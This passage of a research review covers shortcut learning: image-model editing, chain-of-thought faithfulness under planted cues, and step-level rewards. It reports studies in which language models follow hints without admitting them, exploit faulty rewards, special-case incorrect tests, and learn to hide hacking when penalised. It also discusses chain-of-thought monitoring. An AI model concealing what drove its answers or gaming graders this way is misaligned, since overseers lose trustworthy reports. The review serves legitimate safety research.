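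The comparison didn't include penalties on pixel attributions, so it can't show directly whether masks are worth the effort. Dembinsky and colleagues had found, though, that changing the images worked better than penalising attributions.

### Editing a trained network

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to correct a network by editing its weights directly, using as little as one image. Someone first removes the shortcut from the image, for example by covering a coloured patch with skin from elsewhere in the photograph. The edit then makes a layer respond to the original image as it does to the cleaned one.

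Let *k* be a feature that the layer receives from the patched image, and *v*\* the output it gives for the cleaned image. The layer's weights *W* become

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

where *C* summarises the features the layer normally receives and the method chooses Λ to bring *W*′*k* close to *v*\*. Including *C* limits the effect on other images.

Yang and colleagues use Integrated Gradients to decide which layer to edit, with the patched image as the baseline. The attributions in each layer add up to the same change in output, which makes the layers comparable. They choose the layer where the attributions are largest along the direction that the edit can change. An inaccurate attribution could therefore lead them to the wrong layer, but the edit's target comes from the network's own activations. They repeat the process until the two images give similar outputs or overall accuracy has fallen too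 far.

On the skin lesions, the original network scored 87.5% on images with patches and 61.5% on comparable images without them. After edits based on ten cleaned images, these figures were 62.5% and 61.0%, while overall accuracy rose slightly from 79.0% to 80.0%. The edits almost entirely removed the benefit the network got from the patches, but did not make it better at recognising lesions without them.

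The table compares what the remedies require and where they tend to fail:

| Remedy | What people need to know or provide | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution penalty | Where the shortcut is | Masks for some of the images | Copies outside the mask, shortcuts with no location, misleading attributions |
| Changing the masked parts | Where the shortcut is | Masks and extra training images | Shortcuts inside the relevant area |
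| Interactive correction | Enough about the task to spot a wrong reason | Time to check each explanation | Shortcuts that the explanation doesn't reveal |
| P-ClArC and RR-ClArC | Which images contain the shortcut | Minutes of training for P-ClArC, a long search for settings for RR-ClArC | Few rare examples, or a direction that also carries the core feature |
| Retraining the last layer | The groups for a balanced set of examples | A few passes through a small dataset | Few rare examples, or earlier layers that haven't learned the core feature |
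| Group DRO | The group of every training and validation example | Often hundreds of passes through the data | Small or empty groups |
| Generated images with a teacher | The correct label for each generated image | An image generator and thousands of judgements | Poor generated images, which can be hard to detect |
| UNMASK | No shortcut in advance | Many calls to language models | Patterns that code can't express |
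| Rewritten premises | No shortcut in advance | Language models to write and check the examples | Shortcuts other than word pairs in the hypothesis |
| Editing the weights | The shortcut and how to remove it from an image | One to 20 cleaned images | Networks that haven't learned the core feature well |

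## When a language model is trained to admit a shortcut, does it stop using it?

Most of the remedies above require someone to find the shortcut first. This might be easier with a language model that writes a chain of thought before its answer, because what influenced the answer could appear in the text. Researchers have trained models to admit such influences and, separately, to ignore them, and a model can learn to do either without learning the other.

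### Asking the same question with and without a hint

In the usual experiment, researchers add a cue to a multiple-choice question, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model answers C without the cue and A with it, the cue probably changed the answer. They then check whether the chain of thought lists the cue as a reason. If it contains only arguments for A, it is unfaithful, because a reader couldn't tell from it that the model would otherwise have answered C.

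Miles Turpin and three colleagues introduced the experiment in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, the prompt began with example questions that all had the answer "(A)". Models then wrote reasoning that justified "(A)" on a new question without mentioning the pattern.

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to nine kinds of cue. In one example, GPT-3.5 reasoned that oil spills reduce the nutrients available to plants, but when a cue favoured the other answer, it argued that oil breaks down and increases them. The researchers read 1,040 responses that agreed with a cue. GPT-3.5's reasoning acknowledged the cue's influence in 4% of cases for two cue types and never for the others.

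Checking the logic of the reasoning wouldn't have exposed the problem either. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses to prompts with cues contained coherent reasoning for the wrong answer that the cue suggested.

Newer models trained to reason at length may be more open about cues, but they still leave some out. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies on this, including *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and others, 2025).

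*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) tested six model families on four types of cue and found that models followed the cues between 4% and 98% of the time. Some changes of answer are due to chance. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) found that gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, changed its answer 4% of the time when they asked the same question twice without a cue, and 35% of the time when they used their main set of cues.

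Even without artificially planted cues, a model's reasoning can omit something that affected its decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model suggest features that might affect decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions. They added or removed each feature and compared the decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when an applicant belonged to a minority religion, but its reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In many other cases, the seven models tested did mention the feature.

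*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. For example, a hint might lead a model to recheck a calculation and find a real mistake, and the corrected calculation would then be a fair account of how the model reached its answer. But someone trying to remove a shortcut still needs to know that the answer depended on the hint.

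### Training the text to report the cue

Turpin and colleagues' method, verbalization fine-tuning, trains a model on reasoning that attributes the answer to the cue. They first ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on questions with and without cues. When a cue changed Llama's answer but its reasoning didn't say so, a stronger model edited Llama's reasoning from the version without the cue, changing as little as possible, so that it ended in the cued answer and gave the cue as the reason. When the cue hadn't changed the answer, they trained Llama on its original reasoning from the version without the cue.

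They used two cues for this training and tested the model on five others. Among answers that a new cue had influenced, the share whose reasoning reported the influence rose from 8% to 43%. To measure how much influence still went unreported, they used

undetected rate = (1 − reporting rate) × following rate

This fell from 9% to 6%. Dividing 9% by 0.92 and 6% by 0.57 shows that Llama followed the new cues about 10% of the time before training and slightly more often afterwards, so the improvement came entirely from Llama reporting the cues more.

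Turpin and colleagues then trained the models by reinforcement learning with a deliberately faulty reward, which paid for the wrong answer that the cue suggested. This imitates a grading system whose mistakes follow a pattern that a model can learn to exploit. They compared verbalization fine-tuning with consistency training, which trains a model to answer as if the cue weren't there. These were the results on the cues that the earlier training hadn't covered, in percent:

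| Earlier training | Undetected before faulty reward | Followed cue afterwards | Reported it afterwards | Undetected afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | over 99 | 11 | 88 |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | 6 | over 99 | 94 | 6 |
| Consistency training | 2.5 | over 99 | 1 | 99 |

Every model learned to follow the cues almost all the time. Verbalization fine-tuning didn't prevent this, but it usually let people reading the reasoning see that it was happening.

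The 94% doesn't show that the model can tell when the cue influenced it, because a model that always blamed the cue would score 100%. To check for this, Turpin and colleagues averaged the share of influenced answers where the model reported the influence and the share of uninfluenced answers where it reported none. Guessing would score 50%. The model scored 68% before training with the faulty reward, reached 77% during that training and fell to 57% towards the end, when it reported an influence almost every time. Always reporting the cue is accurate if the cue always decides the answer, but it would cause false alarms in ordinary use.

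The reports also became less useful. Before the faulty reward, most included both the cued answer and the one the model would otherwise have given. Afterwards, most mentioned only that there was a hint.

### Rewarding reports that predict behaviour

Hase and Potts' method, Counterfactual Simulation Training, tests each piece of reasoning by whether it helps another model predict a changed answer. This is the counterfactual simulatability criterion described earlier. For cues, it works as follows:

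1. The researchers take a question with two options and add a cue, which favours the wrong option 80% of the time. They pair it with the same question without the cue.
2. The model answers both questions and writes out its reasoning.
3. A second language model, the simulator, reads the reasoning and answer for the question with the cue, then predicts the model's answer without it. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is correct. The simulator also makes a prediction from the answer alone, to show whether the reasoning helped.
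4. If the reasoning fails, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it to say that the cue influenced the answer. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version that lets the simulator predict correctly.
5. The model trains to write the faithful versions and avoid the unfaithful ones. Steps 2 to 5 then repeat for up to six rounds.

For a question *x* with the cue, let *r*⁺ and *y*⁺ be the faithful reasoning and its answer, and *r*⁻ and *y*⁻ the unfaithful reasoning and its answer. The loss is

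L = −R log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − λR log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x) + ε)

The first term falls as the faithful text becomes more probable, and the second falls as the unfaithful text becomes less probable. For instance, −log(1 − *p*) is 2.3 when *p* is 0.9 and 0.1 when *p* is 0.1. The constant λ is 0.4, and ε is a small number that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. *R* gives extra weight to examples where the reasoning changed the simulator's prediction from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

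On SNLI, the sentence pairs from the previous experiments, the simulator initially detected 12% of the answers that a cue had changed. After gpt-oss-120b was trained this way, the simulator detected 87% and raised false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases.

For most comparisons, Hase and Potts combine the two kinds of error in one score:

G-mean = √(detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate))

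A model that blamed the cue every time would score zero. Across four datasets, training raised the score by 31 to 48 points. (The SNLI figures above would imply a rise of at least 57, so they may come from a different run.)

Instructions and longer reasoning helped much less than training. On MMLU, telling Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, exactly how the test worked raised its score by 11 points, compared with 36 for training. Giving gpt-oss-120b more room to reason made little difference. Hase and Potts also tested verbalization fine-tuning on gpt-oss-120b, where it produced a gain of 5 points, compared with 27 for their own method.

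Rewriting was important because, without it, the model had to produce faithful reasoning by chance before training could reward it. Training without rewriting took more than ten hours to reach a score that training with rewriting reached in two, and it plateaued at about 67% on new cues, compared with 81% with rewriting.

Training worked badly for cues that argue against an option, such as a fake code comment marking it as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. The cues against an option changed 18% of the model's answers. The model learned to report them perfectly on the training questions, but this didn't carry over to new questions with the same four cues. Hase and Potts suspect that the negation in these cues causes the difficulty.

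The method also has trouble when the model can't tell which influence to report. In one variation, Hase and Potts put the cue only in the second question, so the model had to guess which cue to discuss and anticipate how it would affect the answer. When a language model wrote more varied changes to the questions, such as replacing "most" with "least", the simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points at best.

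### An accurate report of a shortcut still in use

Counterfactual Simulation Training doesn't try to change which evidence the model uses. Hase and Potts say that a trained model may still defer to a professor's opinion. In one of their examples, Qwen3-235B reasoned to the correct verdict on an arson question, then wrote that it would change its answer because a Stanford professor disagreed.

The loss can encourage a model to follow cues. When a cue has influenced an answer, the faithful text includes both the admission and the cued answer, so training makes both more probable. Hase and Potts gave these examples a weight of 5 because that kept the rate of cue-following roughly constant in large models. A higher weight can increase cue-following, and a lower one can sometimes reduce it while still improving the model's reports.

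Changing the prompt, without any extra training, can also leave behaviour mostly unchanged. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave AI agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts and compared an ordinary prompt with one that stressed valid solutions. In 552 matched pairs of runs, the number that exploited a shortcut fell only from 337 to 309. In 238 pairs, the agent exploited a shortcut under both prompts. Agents in these pairs explicitly recognised that the solution was invalid 9.7% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 26.5% of the time with the other.

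It is harder to say whether training makes a report describe the process that produced the answer. Before training, the model might give a false argument for the cued answer. Afterwards, it writes its own solution, mentions the cue and switches to the cued answer. It may have learned to use the cue in a new way that matches the text, or to add an explanation after other parts of the network have determined the answer. The simulator can't distinguish these possibilities because both would let it predict the answer without the cue, though that prediction may be enough for finding a shortcut.

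### Training the answer to ignore the cue

Chua and colleagues wanted to stop cues from influencing a model. In bias-augmented consistency training, the model first answers a question without a cue. The researchers then add a cue and train the model to give the same reasoning and answer. For example, if the model first answered C, they train it to still answer C when the question mentions the professor.

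This needs no correct labels and no human judgement of the reasoning. The cue favours a randomly chosen option, so it is sometimes right, which stops the model from learning the opposite shortcut of avoiding whichever answer the user suggests.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 with one kind of cue, a user's suggestion, in many wordings and positions. They measured how much more often it gave the cued wrong answer with the cue than without it. As a control, they trained another copy on its own responses to questions without cues. The figures are percentage points, except that the "Are you sure?" and option-order rows show how often the model changed its answer:

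| Cue | Original | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| The same question appears with a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black square beside an option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Wrong answer attributed to the model | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
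| Average of eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The influence of the trained cue fell by 86%, and that of the others fell by an average of 37%. Some of that improvement came from the extra training on the model's own responses, since the control also improved. Consistency training clearly did more than the control, except for the order of the options. That cue can't be removed from a prompt, because the options must appear in some order.

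Consistency training can make a model's reasoning more faithful without making it mention the cue. If the cue no longer affects the answer, an explanation that leaves it out is accurate. On MMLU, the training also reduced the share of coherent arguments for wrong answers suggested by the cue from 27.2% to 15.1%.

Later methods apply the same idea inside the network. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compare the model's activations on two versions of a prompt. Let *h* be the activation in the model being trained and *h*₀ the activation in the original model. Their activation consistency training minimises

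average of ‖h(prompt with cue) − h₀(prompt without cue)‖²

over the layers and the words that the prompts share after the cue. The activation penalty for X-rays pushed activations in a masked area towards zero, but this one pushes them towards the values they would have without the cue.

Before training with this loss, Irpan and colleagues tried copying the activations directly. With this change, Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, avoided the user's wrong suggestion on 86% of questions, up from 49%. They then trained models, including the much larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, to match either activations or responses, and the two methods reduced agreement with wrong suggestions about equally well. They ran Gemini without its extended reasoning, so its result applies to its answers and not its chain of thought.

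### Correct suggestions lose their influence too

All these tests used cues that pointed to wrong answers, so a model could score well by ignoring every suggestion, including good ones. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, checked four methods for this problem. They tested the two methods above, one that matched the model's attention patterns, and one that used reinforcement learning to match how often the model gave the cued answer.

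Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B were trained on 1,213 questions, each preceded by a user's suggestion. The models gave only an answer, without a chain of thought. All four methods reduced the influence of wrong suggestions of the kind used in training, but the reduction was smaller for other kinds of cue.

Gupta and colleagues then took questions the models had answered wrongly without a cue and added a cue suggesting either the right answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion more than half the time. After training, they followed both much less often, and the two drops differed by no more than seven percentage points.

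This isn't surprising, since ignoring the cue is the best way to satisfy any of the four objectives. Of the 1,213 training suggestions, 239 were correct. In 144 of those cases, Gemma had given a different answer without the suggestion, and it was trained to keep that answer. Changing the targets to account for whether the suggestion was correct mostly weakened the whole effect.

Whether this is a fault depends on the cue. If a black square appears beside an option at random, a model that follows it to the correct answer is right for the wrong reasons, and losing that answer is acceptable. But a user who suggests an answer may know something relevant. Gupta and colleagues cite another experiment from 2026, by Tang and Khanna, in which two larger reasoning models, after similar training, agreed less with users who were right.

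The effect of the training also depended on where the cue appeared. When Gupta and colleagues moved the cue from the start of the prompt to the end, training to match activations or attention patterns removed less than a tenth of the influence of wrong suggestions. Training to match responses made Llama slightly more likely to follow wrong suggestions than it was before training. A test with cues only in the trained position would miss this problem. Chua and colleagues varied the position during training, which may help.

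Gupta and colleagues also examined a small group of attention heads (the parts of the network that carry information between words) through which cues affect the answer. After training, they replaced these heads' activations with their values from the prompt without a cue. This corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors caused by cues, compared with at most 12% for random heads in the same layers. Training had mostly weakened the cues' influence through these heads without removing it.

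Llama's response to the faulty reward is consistent with this. Consistency training had reduced how often it followed new cues from 10% to 2.5%, but the rate rose above 99% once following them was rewarded.

### One question under both kinds of training

One of Hase and Potts' examples is a question about what would happen to the Sun's pull on Mars if the Sun were twice as massive. Option A is four times as much, and option B is twice as much. A comment beside A marks it as the correct answer and includes an instruction not to show the comment to the language model. Gravity is proportional to mass, so the answer is B. Without the comment, gpt-oss-120b chose B. With it, the model chose A and simply stated that A was correct.

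From that response, a simulator would probably predict A for the question without the comment. After Counterfactual Simulation Training, the model worked out that the force doubles and noted that the comment "seems wrong physically". It then chose A because of the comment. The simulator could now predict B for the question without the comment, so the reasoning passed the test even though the answer was still wrong.

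Consistency training would take the model's response to the question without the comment and train the model to give the same response when the comment is in the prompt. That response would explain that doubling the mass doubles the force, and answer B. If this worked, the answer would be right and would no longer depend on the comment, so the reasoning wouldn't need to mention it.

The difference matters more if the comment is right and the model is wrong. Suppose the model answers A on its own and a comment correctly marks B. Counterfactual Simulation Training could teach it to answer B and say that it would have chosen A without the comment. Consistency training would teach it to answer A.

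### Using the report to remove the shortcut

Consistency training requires a version of the prompt without the cue, so developers have to know what to remove. Training a model to report its cues accurately could help them find out. If the model writes in its reasoning that it followed a comment in the prompt, a developer can delete the comment and ask again. If the answer changes, the developer has confirmed that the comment influenced it and has both prompts needed for consistency training.

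The report could also reveal cues that nobody planted. After verbalization fine-tuning on two cues, Llama's reports included some of the influence of five others, and Counterfactual Simulation Training also carried over to new cues. But the new cues were fairly similar to the ones in training. A report can't help if it omits the influence, as often happened with dissuading cues. Systematically changing features of the input, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, can test for such influence without relying on the model's account.

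A person would still have to decide whether the influence was a shortcut. A comment that claims to reveal the answer is clearly a shortcut in a physics test, but a doctor's opinion may be good evidence in a medical question. In that case, the developer would want the model to weigh the opinion properly, which consistency training doesn't teach.

The order of the two kinds of training could also matter. In the Llama experiments, consistency training reduced how often the model reported the influence of new cues from 8% to 4%, and the rate fell to 1% after training with the faulty reward. A developer might therefore keep a separate copy trained to give accurate reports and use it to look for further shortcuts. Turpin and colleagues compared the two methods as alternatives, so their results don't show how well using them together would work.

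If the shortcut comes from a faulty reward, the developer also needs to correct the reward. Turpin and colleagues suggest using the model's reports to find and fix such flaws before retraining. They warn against penalising the model whenever its reasoning admits to exploiting the reward, because enough of this training can teach it to hide the behaviour.

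## Does rewarding good reasoning steps give better reasons or better-looking text?

A chain of thought can contain an invalid step and still end in the right answer. Feedback based only on the answer rewards such a response in full. Step-level feedback also depends on the reasoning, so an invalid step lowers the reward even when the answer is right.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind made an early comparison of the two kinds of feedback. They trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with whole-number answers. For each version of the model, annotators read the reasoning behind 200 correct answers. The trace error is the share of those answers whose reasoning had at least one wrong step.

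For answer-only feedback, the model was given five worked examples, generated 96 solutions to each problem and trained on those with the right answer. For step-level feedback, it either imitated solutions written by people or trained with a reward model, a second language model that scores solutions. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, and this reward model learned from those marks to predict whether the steps so far were correct. Another reward model learned only from whether each solution's final answer was right.

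At test time, the model again wrote 96 solutions per problem. A majority vote or a reward model then picked one of them. The error rates were, in percent:

| Training | Solution picked by | Trace error | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only feedback | Majority vote | 19.8 | 23.5 |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 11.4 | 22.3 |
| Answer-only feedback | Reward model trained on answers | 12.4 | 16.6 |
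| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 4.4 | 14.8 |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 3.5 | 14.1 |
| Imitation, then rewards for good steps | Reward model trained on steps | 3.8 | 12.9 |

With a majority vote, both models got about the same number of answers right, but the one trained with answer-only feedback used faulty reasoning more often. Out of 1,000 problems, it would solve 765, about 151 of them (19.8%) with faulty reasoning. The model trained to imitate people would solve 777, about 89 of them with faulty reasoning. These figures are rough because annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both annotators found it, and 31.7% if one was enough.

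The reward model trained on answers agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, more often than with the answer labels it had been trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for it than working out the answer. When they used this reward model to train the version that had seen only five worked examples, trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

They warn that this may not carry over to other subjects. In maths, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so grading the answers also grades the steps indirectly. Elsewhere, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome, for example when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

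Trace error also measures the model's written steps, which aren't quite the same as its reasons. In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model has to work out how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly multiplied 3 by 2 and then 6 by 2, but the solution counts as a trace error because it wrote that "there are 2 days in a day". Some of the improvement from step-level feedback may therefore be better wording.

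Feedback on reasoning steps showed no sign of making the models more robust either. On algebra problems from a different dataset, every version of the model got 60% to 70% of the answers wrong, with no clear trend by type of feedback. But these problems are a weak test of whether the models had stopped using a shortcut, because they weren't designed to make a particular shortcut fail.

### When better steps change the answer

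Whether step-level feedback improves a model's reasons depends on whether the answer depends on the steps. If *q* is the question, *r* the written reasoning and *a* the answer, then

P(a | q) = Σᵣ P(r | q) × P(a | q, r)

The first factor is how likely the model is to write a given piece of reasoning, and the second is how likely it is to give a particular answer after writing that reasoning. Rewarding good steps raises the first factor for valid reasoning.

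Suppose a model answers correctly 90% of the time after valid reasoning and 20% of the time after invalid reasoning. If training raises the share of valid reasoning from 50% to 80%, accuracy rises from 55% to 76%. But suppose the network works out the answer from the question alone and then writes a justification, so that it is right 55% of the time whatever the text says. The same training would make the text more valid and leave accuracy at 55%. (In practice, training could also change the second factor, since both depend on the same weights.)

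Researchers can test for this by editing a step and letting the model continue. In the face-mask problem, they could change the 6 masks a day to 7. If the model then answers 14, it is using the written number. If it still answers 12, either the text had no effect on the answer or the model noticed the error and corrected it, and researchers can't tell which from the answer alone. A model is more likely to depend on the text when the problem is too hard for it to solve without writing anything down.

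PINTO's small model came close to the second case, because it did almost as well with explanations written for a different question. Better explanations would probably have changed few of its answers.

On GSM8K, using the step-trained reward model to choose among the 96 solutions reduced both trace error and wrong answers, so solutions with valid steps also tended to have right answers. But choosing among solutions doesn't change the model that wrote them, so these results don't show whether rewarding good steps gives a model better reasons or only better-looking text.

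### Where the step grades come from

Hunter Lightman and colleagues extended step-level feedback in 2023 with PRM800K, a much larger set of human step labels for maths. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes these labels as high-quality but slow and expensive to produce, especially when annotators need expert knowledge.

A common substitute is to stop after a step, let a model finish the solution several times, and count how often it succeeds:

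step score = continuations that reach the right answer / all continuations

One method compared in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) scores each step by the fraction of eight continuations that reach the correct answer. This makes steps easy to label, but it brings back much of the problem with grading answers, because it could reward the faulty reasoning that step-level feedback is supposed to catch. If all eight continuations after "there are 2 days in a day" still reach 12, the faulty step scores 1. A valid step in a difficult approach that the model completes only twice scores 0.25. If the prompt contains the answer, every continuation may reach it regardless of the earlier steps.

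*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) instead labels each step by whether it is logically valid given the steps before it. Each step in the training data lists the supporting facts, the rule applied and the conclusion. A whole solution gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. If five steps score 0.95 and one scores 0.2, the solution gets 0.2, whereas an average would be above 0.8 and hide the bad step.

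Reward models also make mistakes. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports earlier findings that existing step-level reward models usually did poorly on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems, and that they did worse than language models instructed to criticise each step. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on step-level reward scores can learn to exploit their systematic errors without reasoning any better. Similarly, penalties on heat maps often improved the maps more than the behaviour.

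Even a perfect validity check would show only that the conclusion follows from the written steps, not that the model used those steps to reach it.

### Rewarding an explanation for what it leaves out

The difference matters most when the prompt contains a shortcut that the model isn't supposed to use. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) studied this in *Truthful or Fabricated?* using preference training, which trains a model to produce responses that a reward model scores highly. The reward model usually receives only the prompt and the response.

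In one of their two tasks, the prompt contained a multiple-choice algebra problem and a "math book" with its solution, and told the model not to use the solution. The reward model scored correct responses above incorrect ones, but lowered the score of a correct response if the model acknowledged using the book. It couldn't detect when the model used the book without mentioning it, so it didn't penalise those responses. A model could therefore get the highest reward by using the solution and leaving that out of its explanation.

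The other task was to fill a gap in a sentence with a male or female pronoun. The sentence mentioned someone's profession, such as toolmaker, and the prompt included an instruction not to rely on stereotypes.

To test whether Llama 3.1 8B used the forbidden information, Ferreira and colleagues replaced the solution in the book with one from an unrelated problem. Llama's accuracy was 18.1 percentage points higher with the real solution, but the share of responses that mentioned using the book differed by only 1.6 points.

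They then had the reward model choose the best of 16 responses. Accuracy on the algebra problems rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while admissions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Some of the rise may come from choosing responses with better mathematics. On the pronouns, stereotyped answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4%. Admissions rose less, from 23.3% to 30.3%.

Ferreira and colleagues propose giving the reward model evidence about what caused the answer. Before the reward model scores a response, they run the prompt again without the forbidden information. If the answer changes, they add a sentence to the original response saying that the model used the book or relied on stereotypes. The reward model can then penalize the response even if the explanation hid the influence. A more selective version adds the sentence only if the original answer was the correct or stereotyped one and the new answer isn't.

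For training, they sampled ten responses to each prompt and trained Llama to favour the one with the highest score over the one with the lowest. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if it omitted the forbidden information and the model gave the correct or stereotyped answer only when that information was there. These are the percentages of unfaithful explanations with two reward models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 27 billion:

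| Preference training | Algebra, 8B | Algebra, 27B | Pronouns, 8B | Pronouns, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 24.8 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| Ordinary | 25.7 | 27.2 | 13.2 | 20.8 |
| Admission added after any change of answer | 24.5 | 28.3 | 8.0 | 10.7 |
| Admission added selectively | 22.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 12.3 |

Ordinary preference training clearly made explanations less faithful in only one of the four comparisons, the one that used the pronoun task and the larger reward model. The remedy worked well on the pronoun task but barely helped on the algebra problems.

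An explanation can stop counting as unfaithful because the model admits the influence or because the influence disappears. On the pronouns, the remedy reduced the profession's effect on the answers by about seven or eight points compared with ordinary preference training. On the algebra problems, the book's effect fell by at most 2.4 points, so Llama mostly kept using the solutions.

Like consistency training, the remedy requires a developer to know what to remove from the prompt. An answer can also change by chance, which may be partly why the selective version worked better on the algebra problems.

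### Right answers that teach a shortcut

Rewarding only honest answers and ignoring the reasoning can also go wrong, as Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) show in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems along with test cases, one of which was incorrect. An honest program would fail that test, because the only way to pass it was to treat its input as a special case, which they call a hack.

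They first added an instruction to the prompt to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing the solution. With this instruction, the model hacked 28% of the time. They discarded every hack, using a language model as a judge and then checking by hand, which left 146 responses with honest programs. They then trained the model on these responses with the instruction removed from the prompt.

After this training, the model hacked more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When the encouragement was left in the training prompts, training on honest programs made the model hack less often, as one would expect.

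The programs did not game the tests, but the reasoning before them often discussed the tests. For example, one problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, and a test case incorrectly gave 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. The model noted the mistake and wrote that it could add a condition to work around it, but then wrote a correct program. Half of the training responses mentioned a test case, 32% said that the model intended to pass the tests, and 20% identified a test as incorrect.

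Training on a response makes both its reasoning and its answer more likely. Suppose reasoning about the tests leads to a hack 40% of the time and other reasoning leads to one 5% of the time. If training raises the share of reasoning about the tests from 10% to 50%, hacks rise from 8.5% to 22.5%. Training on honest endings should also lower the 40% rate, but perhaps not enough to offset this increase.

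The responses may also have carried traces of the encouragement that were unrelated to their meaning and that only a similar model would pick up. To check, Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same responses. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before this training. But every model hacked more than it did when the training prompts kept the encouragement. The researchers conclude that the content of the reasoning matters, although hidden traces may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini.

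The experiment lacks the most informative control, which is training on the programs without the reasoning. A reader suggested this in the discussion of the post and guessed that most of the increase would disappear. Azarbal agreed that it would be valuable. The result also comes from one kind of coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and the researchers don't think this effect explains why leading models hack today.

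Another reader questioned whether the experiment shows that training reinforces a model's reasons. Training makes the text more likely through whatever weight change is easiest, and that change may not strengthen the computation that first produced the text. The experiment is better evidence that the content of the reasoning text can affect later behaviour, even if all the answers are good.

The same mechanism can be useful in reverse. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, a follow-up from 2026, generates responses with prompts that discourage bad behaviour, then trains on them as though the prompts had permitted that behaviour. This kept models from learning to special-case incorrect tests or flatter users, without correcting the faulty rewards.

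### Leaving the reasoning ungraded

Even if reasoning about a hack makes hacks more likely, penalising that reasoning may not prevent them. Bowen Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that penalising a model for mentioning a shortcut can remove the mention without stopping the behaviour, which leaves the developer without a warning that the problem remains.

OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning, published in September 2026, are meant to preserve that warning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Graders should still penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, which they can recognise from the model's actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model is easier to monitor if its chain of thought states an intention to cheat.

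Developers can break the rule by accident. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the chain of thought during some of the training of models it had already released. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and found no clear evidence that the models had become harder to monitor, according to the announcement reproduced in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*. Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

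Training can still change a model's reasoning when graders don't see it. When a response earns a reward for its answer, reinforcement learning usually makes the reasoning before that answer more likely too, as fine-tuning did for GPT-4o-mini. Hiding the reasoning only removes the pressure to make it look good to the grader.

It also has a drawback, because it gives up step-level feedback on the chain of thought. In the GSM8K experiments, the lowest trace error was 12.4% when only answers were rewarded, compared with 3.5% when step labels were used. Valid steps are useful to a student even if the model found the answer some other way. They may also make errors easier to catch. When Uesato and colleagues let the models skip the 30% of problems where the reward model was least confident, wrong answers fell by a factor of about five for the model that had imitated human solutions and about three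 for the one trained on answers alone.

Grading the steps is riskier when the model has another way to get the answer. A GSM8K prompt doesn't contain the solution, so a model that only tidied up its text would still get hard problems wrong, and better reasoning is the more reliable way to earn the reward. With the math book in the prompt, the model can copy the answer and write a valid derivation around it. A strict grader would reject "the book gives C, so I choose C" as a step in a proof, so training on its grades would discourage the one sentence that shows where the answer came from.

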